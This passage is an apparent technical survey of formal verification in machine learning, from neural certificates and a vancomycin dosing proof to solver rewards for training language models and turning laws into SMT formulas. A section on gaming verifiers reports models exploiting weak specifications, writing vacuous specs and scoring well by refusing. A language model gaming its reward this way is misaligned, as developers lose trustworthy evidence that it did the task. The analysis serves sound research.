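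Edwards and colleagues train one network as a controller and another as its certificate. The loss penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled points, and an SMT solver searches for violations at other points. A single counterexample has little effect on training, so the program also adds random points around it and points where the violation is worse. Before each check, the program rounds the certificate's weights to simplify the solver's task, so the proof applies to the rounded network.

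This loop may keep rejecting a valid certificate because dReal, one of the solvers that Edwards and colleagues use, accepts counterexamples that break a rule only if a small tolerance is allowed. When dReal returns "unsatisfiable", however, the proof is sound.

In 2025, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Birmingham applied the loop to hardware designs in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*. They proved both safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). In one example, a counter rises by one at each clock tick, and one signal must stay on until another comes on at a count of 60. The certificate assigns each state a number, which falls from 61 at the start to 1 at a count of 60. Because a whole number with a lower limit cannot keep falling forever, the second signal must eventually come on.

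Giacobbe and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Gurobi, which computes weights that satisfy every condition on the examples collected so far. The loop starts with no examples and collects counterexamples from Bitwuzla, an SMT solver. If Gurobi finds that no weights fit, the program enlarges the network. Gradient descent cannot show this as clearly, and in the bank example it would keep adjusting w without revealing that no value satisfies both rules. A linear function was enough for 48% of the tasks. For the others, the program added a hidden layer, one node at a time.

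The table shows how many of 634 tasks each method solved with a limit of five hours per task. NuXmv, ABC and rIC3 are established hardware verifiers.

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv | ABC | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 78 | 110 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 96 | 129 |

The new method was at least 100 times as fast as the best rival on 43% of the tasks that combined safety and liveness. But for one design, it solved only 7 of the 40 tasks in the safety and combined groups, while nuXmv solved 36. Giacobbe and colleagues caution that these are textbook designs, so the results may not carry over to industrial hardware.

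### Vancomycert

In Vancomycert, a 2026 system for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin, a proof about a network supports a proof about the system around it. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys. Every 12 hours, the network proposes a dose based on the patient's age, weight, temperature, white blood cell count and current drug concentration. Sirman and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical description of the body, the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

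No network verifier can check an unlimited series of doses directly, so the proof has two parts. Marabou proves that, for a single dose, the current concentration plus the most the new dose can add stays within the limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Rocq, a proof assistant, then extends this to any number of doses. This second part relies on each dose reaching its peak before the next one is due, so the contribution of earlier doses can only fall. The concentration is therefore within the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies again.

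The Vehicle language connects the two parts by producing both the Marabou queries and the Rocq statement from the same rule. Marabou's check uses fixed numbers for the patient's absorption and elimination rates, so a patient with different rates needs a new check.

Marabou cannot handle the strict inequalities that result from negating "at most", so the translated rule uses "less than" instead. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must propose a dose below a tiny threshold. The proof treats such a dose as zero, and a real system would have to do the same.

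Sirman and colleagues report that they trained a network on simulated patients in the ordinary way and then verified it, without feeding counterexamples back into training. They point out several weaknesses. Vehicle passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an assumption, without a certificate that Rocq could check, so an error in the translation or a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that a network could meet the rule. A network that always proposed a negligible dose would also pass, so the proof would not reveal poor treatment.

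The description of the body also raises doubts. It assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem also counts only the doses the network has given, not any drug already in the blood. The same argument could cover that drug if the formula included it, but neither Marabou nor Rocq can detect the omission.

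### Obstacles for language models

All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and verifiers can so far handle only very small transformers. The loop makes the size problem worse because each round requires a new proof. It may also require training from scratch, as in the Padova study, where one run trained more than a hundred networks to satisfy a single rule, which nobody could afford to do with a large language model.

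The loop also needs a formula over the network's inputs and outputs, so a faster verifier alone would not be enough. The robot's network receives the distance to the closest child as one of its 28 inputs, so a rule about that distance is easy to write. A language model receives tokens, and the same distance could be worded in many ways or only implied. Goyal and colleagues faced a similar problem with images and excluded rules about objects in front of a car, because finding the pixels that show a moving object is itself a prediction task.

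A language model's outputs raise the same difficulty, because nobody can write a formula that covers every way of promising a firm more than its debt cap allows. Without that formula, the verifier cannot search for violations, and the program cannot compute the nearest compliant answer to use as a training example. The bank could train another network to recognise promises and write the rule in terms of its output. But a proof would then show only that this network never detects a forbidden promise, and the language model could still make one in wording the network misses.

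## Verdicts as rewards for language models, 2025 and 2026

A solver can often check a single answer from a large language model in a fraction of a second, although nobody can prove that a rule holds for everything the model might write. Reinforcement learning can use these checks to train the model. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called a verifiable reward if a deterministic program computes it, rather than a person or another AI model. Z3 can serve as the checker without modification because this method doesn't need a gradient from the solver.

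### Why the verdict needs no slope

The verdict on the one-weight network was flat because the network proposed exactly one loan for each firm. A language model instead gives every possible answer a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A small change in its weights changes the probabilities, and with them the chance that the answer passes. That chance has a slope even though the verdict on each answer is fixed.

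Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

Only π depends on the model's weights, so the gradient of J is

∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇π(y)

This sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to list. But the gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y) / π(y), so we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) × ∇log π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

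The result is an average over answers drawn from the model, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. The gradient of log π(y) comes from the model, and ordinary language-model training already computes it. The checker contributes only the number r(y). Methods that use this formula are called policy-gradient methods.

Suppose a model has to state a loan amount for a firm that can borrow 8 million more before reaching its cap. It can give only two answers, 8 million and 9 million, and a single weight w sets the probability of the compliant one at p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). Z3 gives a reward of 1 for 8 million and 0 for 9 million, so the expected reward is p. Its slope in w is p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.2. Sampling gives the same slope on average. The compliant answer comes up a fifth of the time and contributes its reward of 1 times the slope of log p, which is 0.8. The other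 answer contributes nothing because its reward is 0, so the average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

This method gives noisy estimates of the slope. A single sample gives either 0.8 or 0, and the standard deviation of 0.32 is twice the slope. Reducing the error to a tenth of the slope takes 400 samples, each of which requires a complete answer from the model and a run of the checker. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that come with proofs, and a single training run called the verifier about 200,000 times.

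The model also learns least from this method when its answers rarely comply. If only one answer in a thousand complies, four samples include a compliant one 0.4% of the time. Otherwise, every reward is 0, and so is the estimated gradient. Many systems therefore first train the model to imitate correct examples, then switch to rewards once it succeeds reasonably often.

### Comparing answers within a group

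Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so their slopes sum to zero. With a baseline of 0.2 in the example, the compliant answer gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the other gives −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.24, so 225 samples give the same precision as 400 without the baseline.

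An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward from a partly written answer and uses the prediction as the baseline. Tan points out that this is difficult when the verifier gives its verdict only at the end, since half a proof says little about whether the whole will succeed. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, does without the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates an advantage for each:

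advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how much one update can change the model. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where success or failure is rare, so the result is no longer exactly the gradient of the expected reward.

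FormaFin, the system that Hall and Eiers built for loan agreements, uses GRPO to train small language models to translate clauses into SMT formulas. For a clause that caps debt at 3.0 times earnings, Z3 tests each formula at three ratios: 2.94, 3.0 and 3.06. A borrower must be able to comply at the first two and must be in breach at 3.06. If s is the share of tests passed, the reward is

0.3 + 0.7 × s

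A formula gets 0 if it does not parse or does not have the required list of parameters. Suppose the model writes these four formulas, where D is debt and E is earnings:

| Formula | Failed tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| D ≤ 3.0 × E | None | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| D < 3.0 × E | 3.0 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| D ≤ 3.5 × E | 3.06 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| D ≤ 3.0 × E, with a bracket missing | Does not parse | 0 | −1.68 |

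The mean reward is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Two of the formulas are wrong but score above the mean, so their advantage is positive and this update makes them more likely. If the model later stops leaving out brackets and the fourth formula also earns 0.77, the wrong formulas each have an advantage of −0.58 and the correct one has an advantage of 1.73. The same reward can therefore teach the model to write valid formulas first and correct ones later.

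When all four formulas score the same, whether they are all correct or all share a mistake, every difference from the mean is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. This happened often in FormaFin's training, where only 24.1% of steps provided any learning signal. Tan used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards such groups.

### Training FormaFin

Hall and Eiers first train their model to imitate a larger teacher model, which translates 1,000 clauses into formulas. They discard translations that Z3 cannot parse, that use undeclared parameters or that another model judges unfaithful to the clause, and train on the remaining 789.

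Reinforcement learning then uses 828 different clauses, for which nobody has written a correct formula. A teacher model lists the limits, dates and conditions in each clause, and Z3 runs its tests around every limit, at each date and under each condition where the limit applies. The reward therefore needs no reference formula, but it depends on the teacher model's list. Hall and Eiers keep only clauses whose listed limits and dates all appear in the text. This check catches invented numbers, but not a real number paired with the wrong date.

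The benchmark has 143 clauses from borrowers that do not appear in the training data. Its 2,527 questions cover whether a borrower complies, how far its earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more debt it could take on. Z3 calculates the answers from the model's formula and from figures that Hall and Eiers made up for the borrower. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

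| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.2% |
| Imitation only | 85.8% |
| Imitation, then rewards from an AI judge | 91.4% |
| Imitation, then solver rewards, all or nothing | 95.0% |
| Imitation, then solver rewards with partial credit | 94.8% |

For the first 250 of 1,000 steps, the three rewards worked equally well. After that, the model trained with the AI judge stalled near 91%. Its remaining errors were small, such as a wrong threshold, and a test exactly at the limit exposes these better than a judge that reads the formula. The all-or-nothing version of the solver reward gives only 1 or 0, like the judge, so partial credit does not explain the solver's advantage. Partial credit provided a signal in 24.1% of training steps, compared with 15.6% without it, but this made no difference to the final accuracy.

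The same training brought two other models to 92.6% and 96.8%. The second of these, Llama-3.1-8B, had reached only 34.9% after imitation. At that stage, 82 of its 143 formulas were unusable, 56 of them because of malformed parameter lists, usually with missing brackets. After reinforcement learning, only one was unusable. Much of this model's gain therefore came from learning the notation, not from understanding loan agreements better.

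The reward also became a weaker indicator of benchmark accuracy as the models improved. Average reward and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across 45 saved versions of the models, but 0.40 among the versions from the reinforcement-learning stage, because the reward levelled off near 0.93.

### Formulas that pass every test and are still wrong

Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer in every benchmark case. Z3 then compared them with the reference formulas and proved that 50 differ for some borrower or date. Of these, 47 apply a limit before its effective date. No benchmark case covered such a date. The reward had tested each limit only at dates when it applied, so training did not penalize errors at earlier dates.

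Another weakness is that the references come from two AI models that agreed with each other, not from lawyers. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that keeping only the clauses on which the models agreed favours simple ones. FormaFin's accuracy was 96.3% on clauses with fixed limits but 88.8% on those with date schedules or conditions.

A bank that uses the system has no reference formulas, so Hall and Eiers propose comparing the formulas of two separately trained models. Z3 either proves that the two formulas are equivalent or returns a case in which they differ. The formulas from two separately trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model agreed on 132 of the 143 clauses. The models' accuracy was 98.4% on those clauses and 38.4% on the other 11, so disagreement is a good reason to have an analyst review a clause.

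Agreement between the two runs is weaker evidence, since 19 of the 132 formulas they agreed on still differ from the reference. Sixteen of those differ only for dates up to and including the day a limit takes effect. Both runs started from the same imitation-trained model, so they can share its mistakes. Models from different families agreed on only 78% to 79% of clauses, but 99.9% to 100% of those shared answers were correct. A bank can therefore reduce its errors by sending more clauses to analysts.

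### Rules about how an agent works

Some rules govern how an AI system reaches an answer. For example, a bank might require an agent (a language model that can use tools such as databases and payment systems) to read a firm's latest accounts before proposing a loan and to get approval before transferring money. The final answer doesn't show whether the agent took these steps.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a language for rules of this kind, based on temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One example rule requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. The checker reads the trace, the complete record of the agent's tool calls, and evaluates each rule on it. All the values are known, so the checker doesn't have to search for a satisfying assignment as an SMT solver does. Like a solver, however, it gives reliable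 verdicts and no gradient, which is what matters for training.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

If the weights add up to 8 and the agent breaks one rule with a weight of 2, the score is 0.75. The weights are a matter of judgement. Elkoussy and Perez give most of the weight to the order and number of tool calls and little to their exact arguments, because one early arithmetic error can make every later argument wrong.

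Training used a model with 4 billion parameters and 300 short tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The tools had names such as "tool_a" and performed simple arithmetic on whole numbers, so the model could not rely on knowledge of the world and had to follow the procedure. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace, so the results do not show the effect of the compliance score alone.

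| Test tasks | Correct answers before and after | Average compliance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, new numbers | 4.8%, 67.5% | 0.564, 0.850 |
| Patterns excluded from training | 7.7%, 46.2% | 0.628, 0.803 |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 23.1%, 61.5% | 0.647, 0.772 |
| Full benchmark of longer tasks | 13.4%, 57.2% | 0.562, 0.775 |

On patterns excluded from training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 points. That test had only 39 tasks, and the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 18. The gain with new tool names suggests that the model had learned something about following procedures, because memorised sequences of names would not have helped there. On the full benchmark, the untrained model cycled through its tools without making progress, and training reduced the average number of tool calls from 50.5 to 9.1.

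Even after training, the model got 0% of tasks right on one pattern, which combines nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward gives no signal when the model cannot produce even part of the required trace.

An average compliance of 0.803 is far from a guarantee. The average doesn't measure how many traces obeyed every rule, and a trace can score well while breaking the most important rule, such as the requirement for approval.

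### Blocking tool calls before they happen

The checker can also use the same rules to block tool calls before they run. It adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the result would definitely break a rule. This works for "never transfer money before approval" but not for "every borrower eventually receives a notice", which an unfinished trace never breaks because the agent could still send the notice later. The checker can test such rules only when the agent has finished.

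Elkoussy and Perez tried two gates on seven models that they had not trained. "Block and warn" stops a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Soft block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows the average compliance scores.

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
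| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn raised the scores of five of the seven models and slightly lowered the scores of the two that had done best without a gate. Soft block raised four scores and lowered three. A gate can lower the score because the score also counts the calls an agent was supposed to make, and an agent whose run ends early never makes the rest. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping can do real harm if it leaves a transaction half finished, and they have no general account of when a gate helps.

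Compliance also predicted correctness poorly. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next answered 43.3% correctly with a score of 0.874.

### Other ways to learn from a solver

*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, WARP, to write a formula describing which inputs make a program run longest. For one version of the sorting program Quicksort, for example, three numbers take longest to sort when they are already in order. Existing tools can work out such conditions for short inputs but are too slow for long ones, so WARP has to extend the pattern from short inputs to long ones. Its main reward depends on whether Z3 can prove its formula equivalent to the correct one. With 3 billion parameters, WARP outperformed other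 models of its size and some much larger ones. Equivalence is a demanding test, but it requires a correct formula for every training example, which FormaFin does not need.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier uses an SMT solver. A specification describes what must be true of a program's output. The verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is useful. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list. The specification "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" is true of this program, but on its own it would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

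SpecRL runs each program, changes its outputs to wrong ones, and rewards a verified specification for every wrong output it rules out. In a test on unfamiliar programs, specifications from a 7-billion-parameter model ruled out an average of 24.30% of wrong outputs, up from 18.15%. Scoring took almost half of each training step, and the verifier accounted for most of the work in Dafny.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Z3 to select training examples rather than to compute a reward. A teacher model attempts each problem and can query Z3 as it works. The system keeps attempts that reach the right answer and include a meaningful, error-free query. A smaller model learns to imitate these attempts, then trains on pairs of better and worse attempts. On 37 sets of problems, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. The model also became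 more consistent, with the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rising from 64.1% to 91.7%.

### Can a model game a sound verifier?

Heydari and Leowald propose training legal AI with GRPO and rewards from a verifier, and claim that this reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense". A model that has to satisfy a human or AI judge may learn to please the judge instead of meeting the standard. They argue that a sound verifier never certifies a false proof, so it can never reward one.

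This claim has some support as a comparison with AI judges. FormaFin learned more from solver tests than from a judge. And if a sound verifier reports that an output satisfies a formula, it does. But the formula, or the tests around it, may not capture what the developer wanted.

In an earlier version of FormaFin, the reward accepted any list of parameters and the tests did not fix the reporting date, so a formula lost nothing by ignoring the date. After training, 48 of the 143 formulas had no date parameter and 7 did not parse. Accuracy was 58.4%, down from 85.8% after imitation alone. If the evaluation accepts formulas with missing parameters, accuracy is 91.3%, compared with 90.0% after imitation alone. The model had therefore become no worse at representing the limits, but the rest of the system could not use many of its formulas. The training data for this run also included clauses that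 Hall and Eiers later filtered out, so the missing parameter check may not explain the whole difference.

A Dafny program can have a vacuous specification, such as the postcondition "true", which the verifier rightly accepts for any program. SpecRL's reward gives 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and 0.50 for ruling out wrong outputs. Without a safeguard, a vacuous specification would score 0.50, while a serious one that fails to verify would score 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to vacuous specifications, and also to programs that change the original code or tell the verifier to assume what it should prove.

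In a test with a smaller model, removing the verifier from SpecRL's reward led to specifications that ruled out more wrong outputs (29.42% compared with 22.24%), but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write strong specifications that the verifier could not prove the programs met.

FormaFin's current reward has a similar loophole. A formula that every borrower satisfies passes the tests at 2.94 and 3.0 and fails only at 3.06, so it would earn 0.77, as much as a near miss. Only formulas that pass all three tests can score higher.

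Tan's experiment is the clearest case, because the model had to write programs for given specifications and got no reward if it altered a specification or switched off the verifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan examined the model's answers to five of these tasks. In one, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification already included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The proofs were valid, but the model had not solved the tasks that the specifications were supposed to describe.

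Tan removed the easiest tasks and those with weak or revealing specifications, then trained again. The average reward on new tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were harder in other ways too, and five tasks are a small sample, so these figures do not show how much of the original gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

An agent can also satisfy a rule about its conduct by doing nothing the rule applies to. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every name and number in an answer must appear in something a tool returned. A refusal contains no names or numbers, so it obeys the rule. When they instructed larger models to rely only on retrieved evidence, compliance rose, mostly because the models refused more often. Nobody had trained these models on the rule, but a reward based on it alone would give a refusal the maximum score.

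Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested their proposal, and they accept that a formula may encode the wrong law. As a partial safeguard, they suggest translating each formula back into ordinary language and comparing it with the statute. But that comparison requires judging meaning, so an AI model would probably have to make it, which would bring back the kind of judge that the verifier was meant to replace. Their claim is sound for a fixed formula that matches its author's intent, but it is much weaker in their own application, where the model writes the formula and legal terms such as "reasonable" may have no settled translation.

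### A higher rate of compliance is not a guarantee

Reinforcement learning does not make violations impossible, even with a perfect formula. Training only shifts the probabilities that a language model gives to tokens, and every token keeps some probability unless another program blocks it, as in constrained decoding.

The training signal also weakens as compliance improves. If 99% of a model's answers comply, a group of four contains a violation only about 4% of the time, or 0.4% at 99.9% compliance. In the other groups, a pass-or-fail reward gives every answer the same score, so they provide no training signal. Learning therefore slows as violations become rarer, though those that remain may be serious.

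A check on every answer avoids this problem because it also works on a model that usually fails. Hall and Eiers used FormaFin's formulas to check seven other models' answers to the benchmark questions, and accepted an answer only if it matched the formula's result within a small tolerance. The weakest model, Mistral-7B without special training, got 24.1% of the questions right, but 99.0% of its accepted answers were correct. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 97.0% right overall and 99.9% among accepted answers. The few wrong answers the check accepted came from wrong formulas, and it also rejected about 4% to 6% of correct answers.

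Training reduces the number of attempts a model needs to pass such a check. If attempts are independent and 25% of them pass, the model needs four on average to produce an acceptable answer. At 95%, it needs just over one. The guarantee comes from the checker in both cases, so a bank that removes the checker after training loses the guarantee, even though the model keeps its higher pass rate.

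## Translating laws and contracts into formulas, 2025 and 2026

All the guarantees so far apply only to a formula, which may misstate the law or contract. The difference between a rule and its formula is called the specification gap. No training method removes it, because losses, proofs and rewards all start from the formula. Language models now write many of these formulas, so their translations need checking too.

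### A German deadline

Deadline rules are among the easiest legal rules to formalise. In Germany, they are set out in sections 187 to 193 of the Civil Code. Suppose a bank's notice reaches a borrower on 31 January 2026 and allows one month to repay. Section 187 excludes the day of the event, so the month runs from 1 February. Under section 188, it would end on the 31st of the next month, but because February has no 31st, it ends on the last day, 28 February. That is a Saturday, so section 193 moves the deadline to the next working day, Monday 2 March.

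Under an exception in Section 187, if a period starts at the beginning of a named day, that day counts. A one-month lease from 1 March therefore ends on 31 March.

Statutes often consist of a general rule followed by exceptions. In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced a programming language built around this pattern, with code close enough to the legal text for lawyers to follow. A Catala program uses an exception if exactly one applies, and otherwise uses the general rule if no exception applies. It reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once, and a gap if neither the general rule nor any exception applies.

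Heydari and Leowald propose extending Catala with obligations and date arithmetic, and using Z3 to search for violations. For the deadline rules, their checker is meant to prove three things for every possible date:

- Exactly one of the two starting rules applies.
- The deadline never falls before the event that triggers it.
- Section 193 never moves a deadline to an earlier day.

Even proofs that cover every date don't show that the deadline is right. In their summary of section 188, for example, Heydari and Leowald write that a period ends on "the day corresponding to the day preceding the trigger". Under a literal reading, one month from a notice received on 10 March would end on 9 April, a day early, and the one-month lease from 1 March would end on 28 March, three days early. This may be loose wording, but a formula that copied it would still pass all three checks.

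### Open texture

Many legal rules are less precise than a deadline. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank used as a war memorial. Lawyers call this uncertainty open texture. A programmer can define "vehicle" to include or exclude the tank, and a solver will apply either definition consistently, but it cannot determine which one the law requires.

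Heydari and Leowald respond by proposing two levels of guarantee. For determinate rules, such as deadlines and tax calculations, their system would prove that the result follows from the formula. For open-textured rules, it would check only the structure of the argument.

One of their examples is a US constitutional test of whether Congress may regulate an activity because it substantially affects interstate commerce. They list five factors, including whether the activity is economic. A language model decides whether each factor supports regulation, opposes it or is neutral, and gives a reason. The checker then confirms that the analysis covers all five factors, in the right order and without contradictions. It cannot check whether the activity is economic, so two analyses that reach opposite conclusions can both pass.

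The second guarantee is therefore much weaker than the first. It would catch a missing step but not a bad judgement. Heydari and Leowald report no benchmark for either guarantee.

One objection is that people rarely go to court over rules as clear as section 187. If most contested law is open-textured, the proofs cover mainly the easy questions. Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles open questions, using the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. The decision ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must also ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger. A child's tricycle poses no such danger, so the ban doesn't apply. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has yet weighed, so whether the ban applies to it remains open.

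This reply is partly convincing, but someone still has to judge whether the scooter poses the *same* danger. Higher courts can also reject a classification that seemed settled. Heydari and Leowald cite a case where an appeals court held that a dredge was not a "vessel", based on an earlier decision about a similar platform. The Supreme Court then ruled that it was. A formula based on the earlier decision would have given the wrong answer, even with a valid proof. Heydari and Leowald concede that much difficult reasoning will stay in the second tier until formulas describe the law and the facts in enough detail.

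### How well language models translate rules

Heydari and Leowald cite a 2025 study by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger as evidence that machine translation of law is feasible. In that study, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code follows Catala's grammar but can still misstate the law, for example by wrongly counting the day of the event toward a deadline.

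Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, also checked the meaning of the formulas. They used 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had imposed a penalty. A language model translated the relevant law and the facts of each case into SMT constraints, averaging about 31 per case. On manual review, 86.2% of the translations were correct at the first attempt. Errors included leaving out affected clients and failing to set a fine to zero once the firm complied.

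In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk capital. Under the encoded law, an insurer at this level must carry out an improvement plan and take two further measures, labelled "person removed" and "asset approved". This insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out. Z3 found that the law, the facts and "no penalty" could not all be true, which confirmed the violation. It then used MaxSMT to find the smallest change to the facts that would avoid a penalty, which was to carry out the plan.

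That advice may be incomplete. The listed facts omit the two further measures, and the system lets the solver choose any value for a missing fact, so the solver can treat the measures as already taken. An insurer that followed the advice without taking those measures would still break the encoded law.

The method also has a circular step. If Z3 finds that a case could end without a penalty, the system rewrites the constraints until Z3 finds a violation. Every case in the study ended in a penalty, so a formula that penalised every firm would pass this test. Manual review protected the study from such errors, but a bank with a new case would not know the right outcome in advance. Hsia and colleagues also report that the method scored 100% for restoring compliance, compared with 33.3% for a language model alone. They used the solver's own results as the correct answers, so the 100% is not independent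 evidence that the formulas are right.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) check the reasons officials give for their decisions, using 50 appeals about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 model translated the regulations and the official explanations into formulas. The solver checked each explanation twice, once with the real decision and once with the decision reversed. It gave the expected verdict 97.7% of the time.

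Reversing a decision creates an unusually blatant contradiction, so this is an easy test. In one case, officials ended a person's benefits because the household's monthly income of $2,678.41 was above the limit. The formula for the rule was

income > limit → not eligible

With the real decision, the verdict was "satisfiable", which means only that the formulas do not contradict each other. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla treat this verdict as a sign that the explanation can justify the decision. But the rule excludes households above the income limit without stating that households below it qualify. If the income had been $500, "not eligible" would still be consistent with the formula, and officials could blame a high income that the household did not have.

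The reversed query would catch this error. At $2,678.41, "eligible" contradicts the rule, so the rule and the facts together prove that the household is ineligible. At $500, "eligible" is also satisfiable, so they don't prove that it is ineligible. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla use the reversed query only to test their system, but it would check real explanations better than the original query does.

### Comparing independent translations

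A solver can search a single formula for contradictions and gaps. Given two translations of the same rule, it can also search for a case where they give different answers. If one deadline formula follows section 188 and the other follows the literal summary, Z3 could return 10 March as a date on which they disagree. FormaFin's equivalence proofs for loan clauses use the same idea.

The best reported result for this approach is from Bayless and colleagues in 2025. They had language models translate the same text several times and used symbolic reasoning to check whether the translations were equivalent. Heydari and Leowald cite the result as 99% soundness, outside the legal domain. This is a measured rate that allows occasional errors, unlike the soundness of a solver.

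*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses two translations to create compliance tests for AI agents. In one example, a company manual requires staff to use equipment in stock before ordering more. A monitor is in stock, so an agent that creates a purchase order for one should fail the test.

GPT-5.4 writes two separate formalisations of each passage in the manual. One is a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. The other describes when each tool may be used and what it changes. Z3 then examines sequences of up to 16 tool calls and looks for two kinds of conflict:

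- a sequence that passes every check but breaks the description of the tools
- a sequence that fits the description but fails exactly one check

The first kind suggests that a check is missing or the description is too strict. The second suggests that a check is too strict or the description is too loose. In each of up to five rounds, a language model decides whether to repair the checks or the description.

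The final benchmark includes 285 of the 703 generated tests, or about 41%. Anand and colleagues inspected every test the system had validated and removed a few with technical faults. They found none in which both formalisations contained the same invented rule. This is encouraging, but the same language model wrote both, and a reader who misunderstood the manual in the same way as the model could miss the mistake. Anand and colleagues say their method does not fully certify compliance with the manual.

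Disagreement between translations can also reveal that the rule itself is unclear. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. For each pair of trees with enough conditions in common, a solver listed the combinations of facts on which they disagreed. Another language model turned some of these into short scenarios for lawyers. Even trees with very similar structures disagreed on many cases.

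One scenario concerned an AI system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement. The models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits it, and legal commentators are divided too. The solver cannot settle the question, but it shows that a lawyer has to answer it before anyone relies on the formula. The comparison depends on a language model to match conditions that mean the same thing, and Vernie and Grabmair could not verify those matches. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that repeated translation similarly exposed ambiguities in requirements for medical devices.

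Checking only the verdict of a single translation is a much weaker test. If a model writes the debt cap as D + b ≥ 3E instead of D + b ≤ 3E, the formula is still satisfiable, so the verdict does not reveal the error. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested 950 translations of 197 problems. Of these translations, 260 ran without errors and returned the same verdict as the correct formula but were not equivalent to it. The verdict alone distinguishes such translations from correct ones no better than chance.

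Singh and colleagues trained a language model to read a problem and its translation and estimate whether the translation is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect translation, it ranked the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with about 86% for a vote among five samples. After training, the model doesn't need a correct formula, which makes it useful for new laws. But because its estimates are learned, they don't prove that a translation is correct.

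### Errors that a solver cannot find

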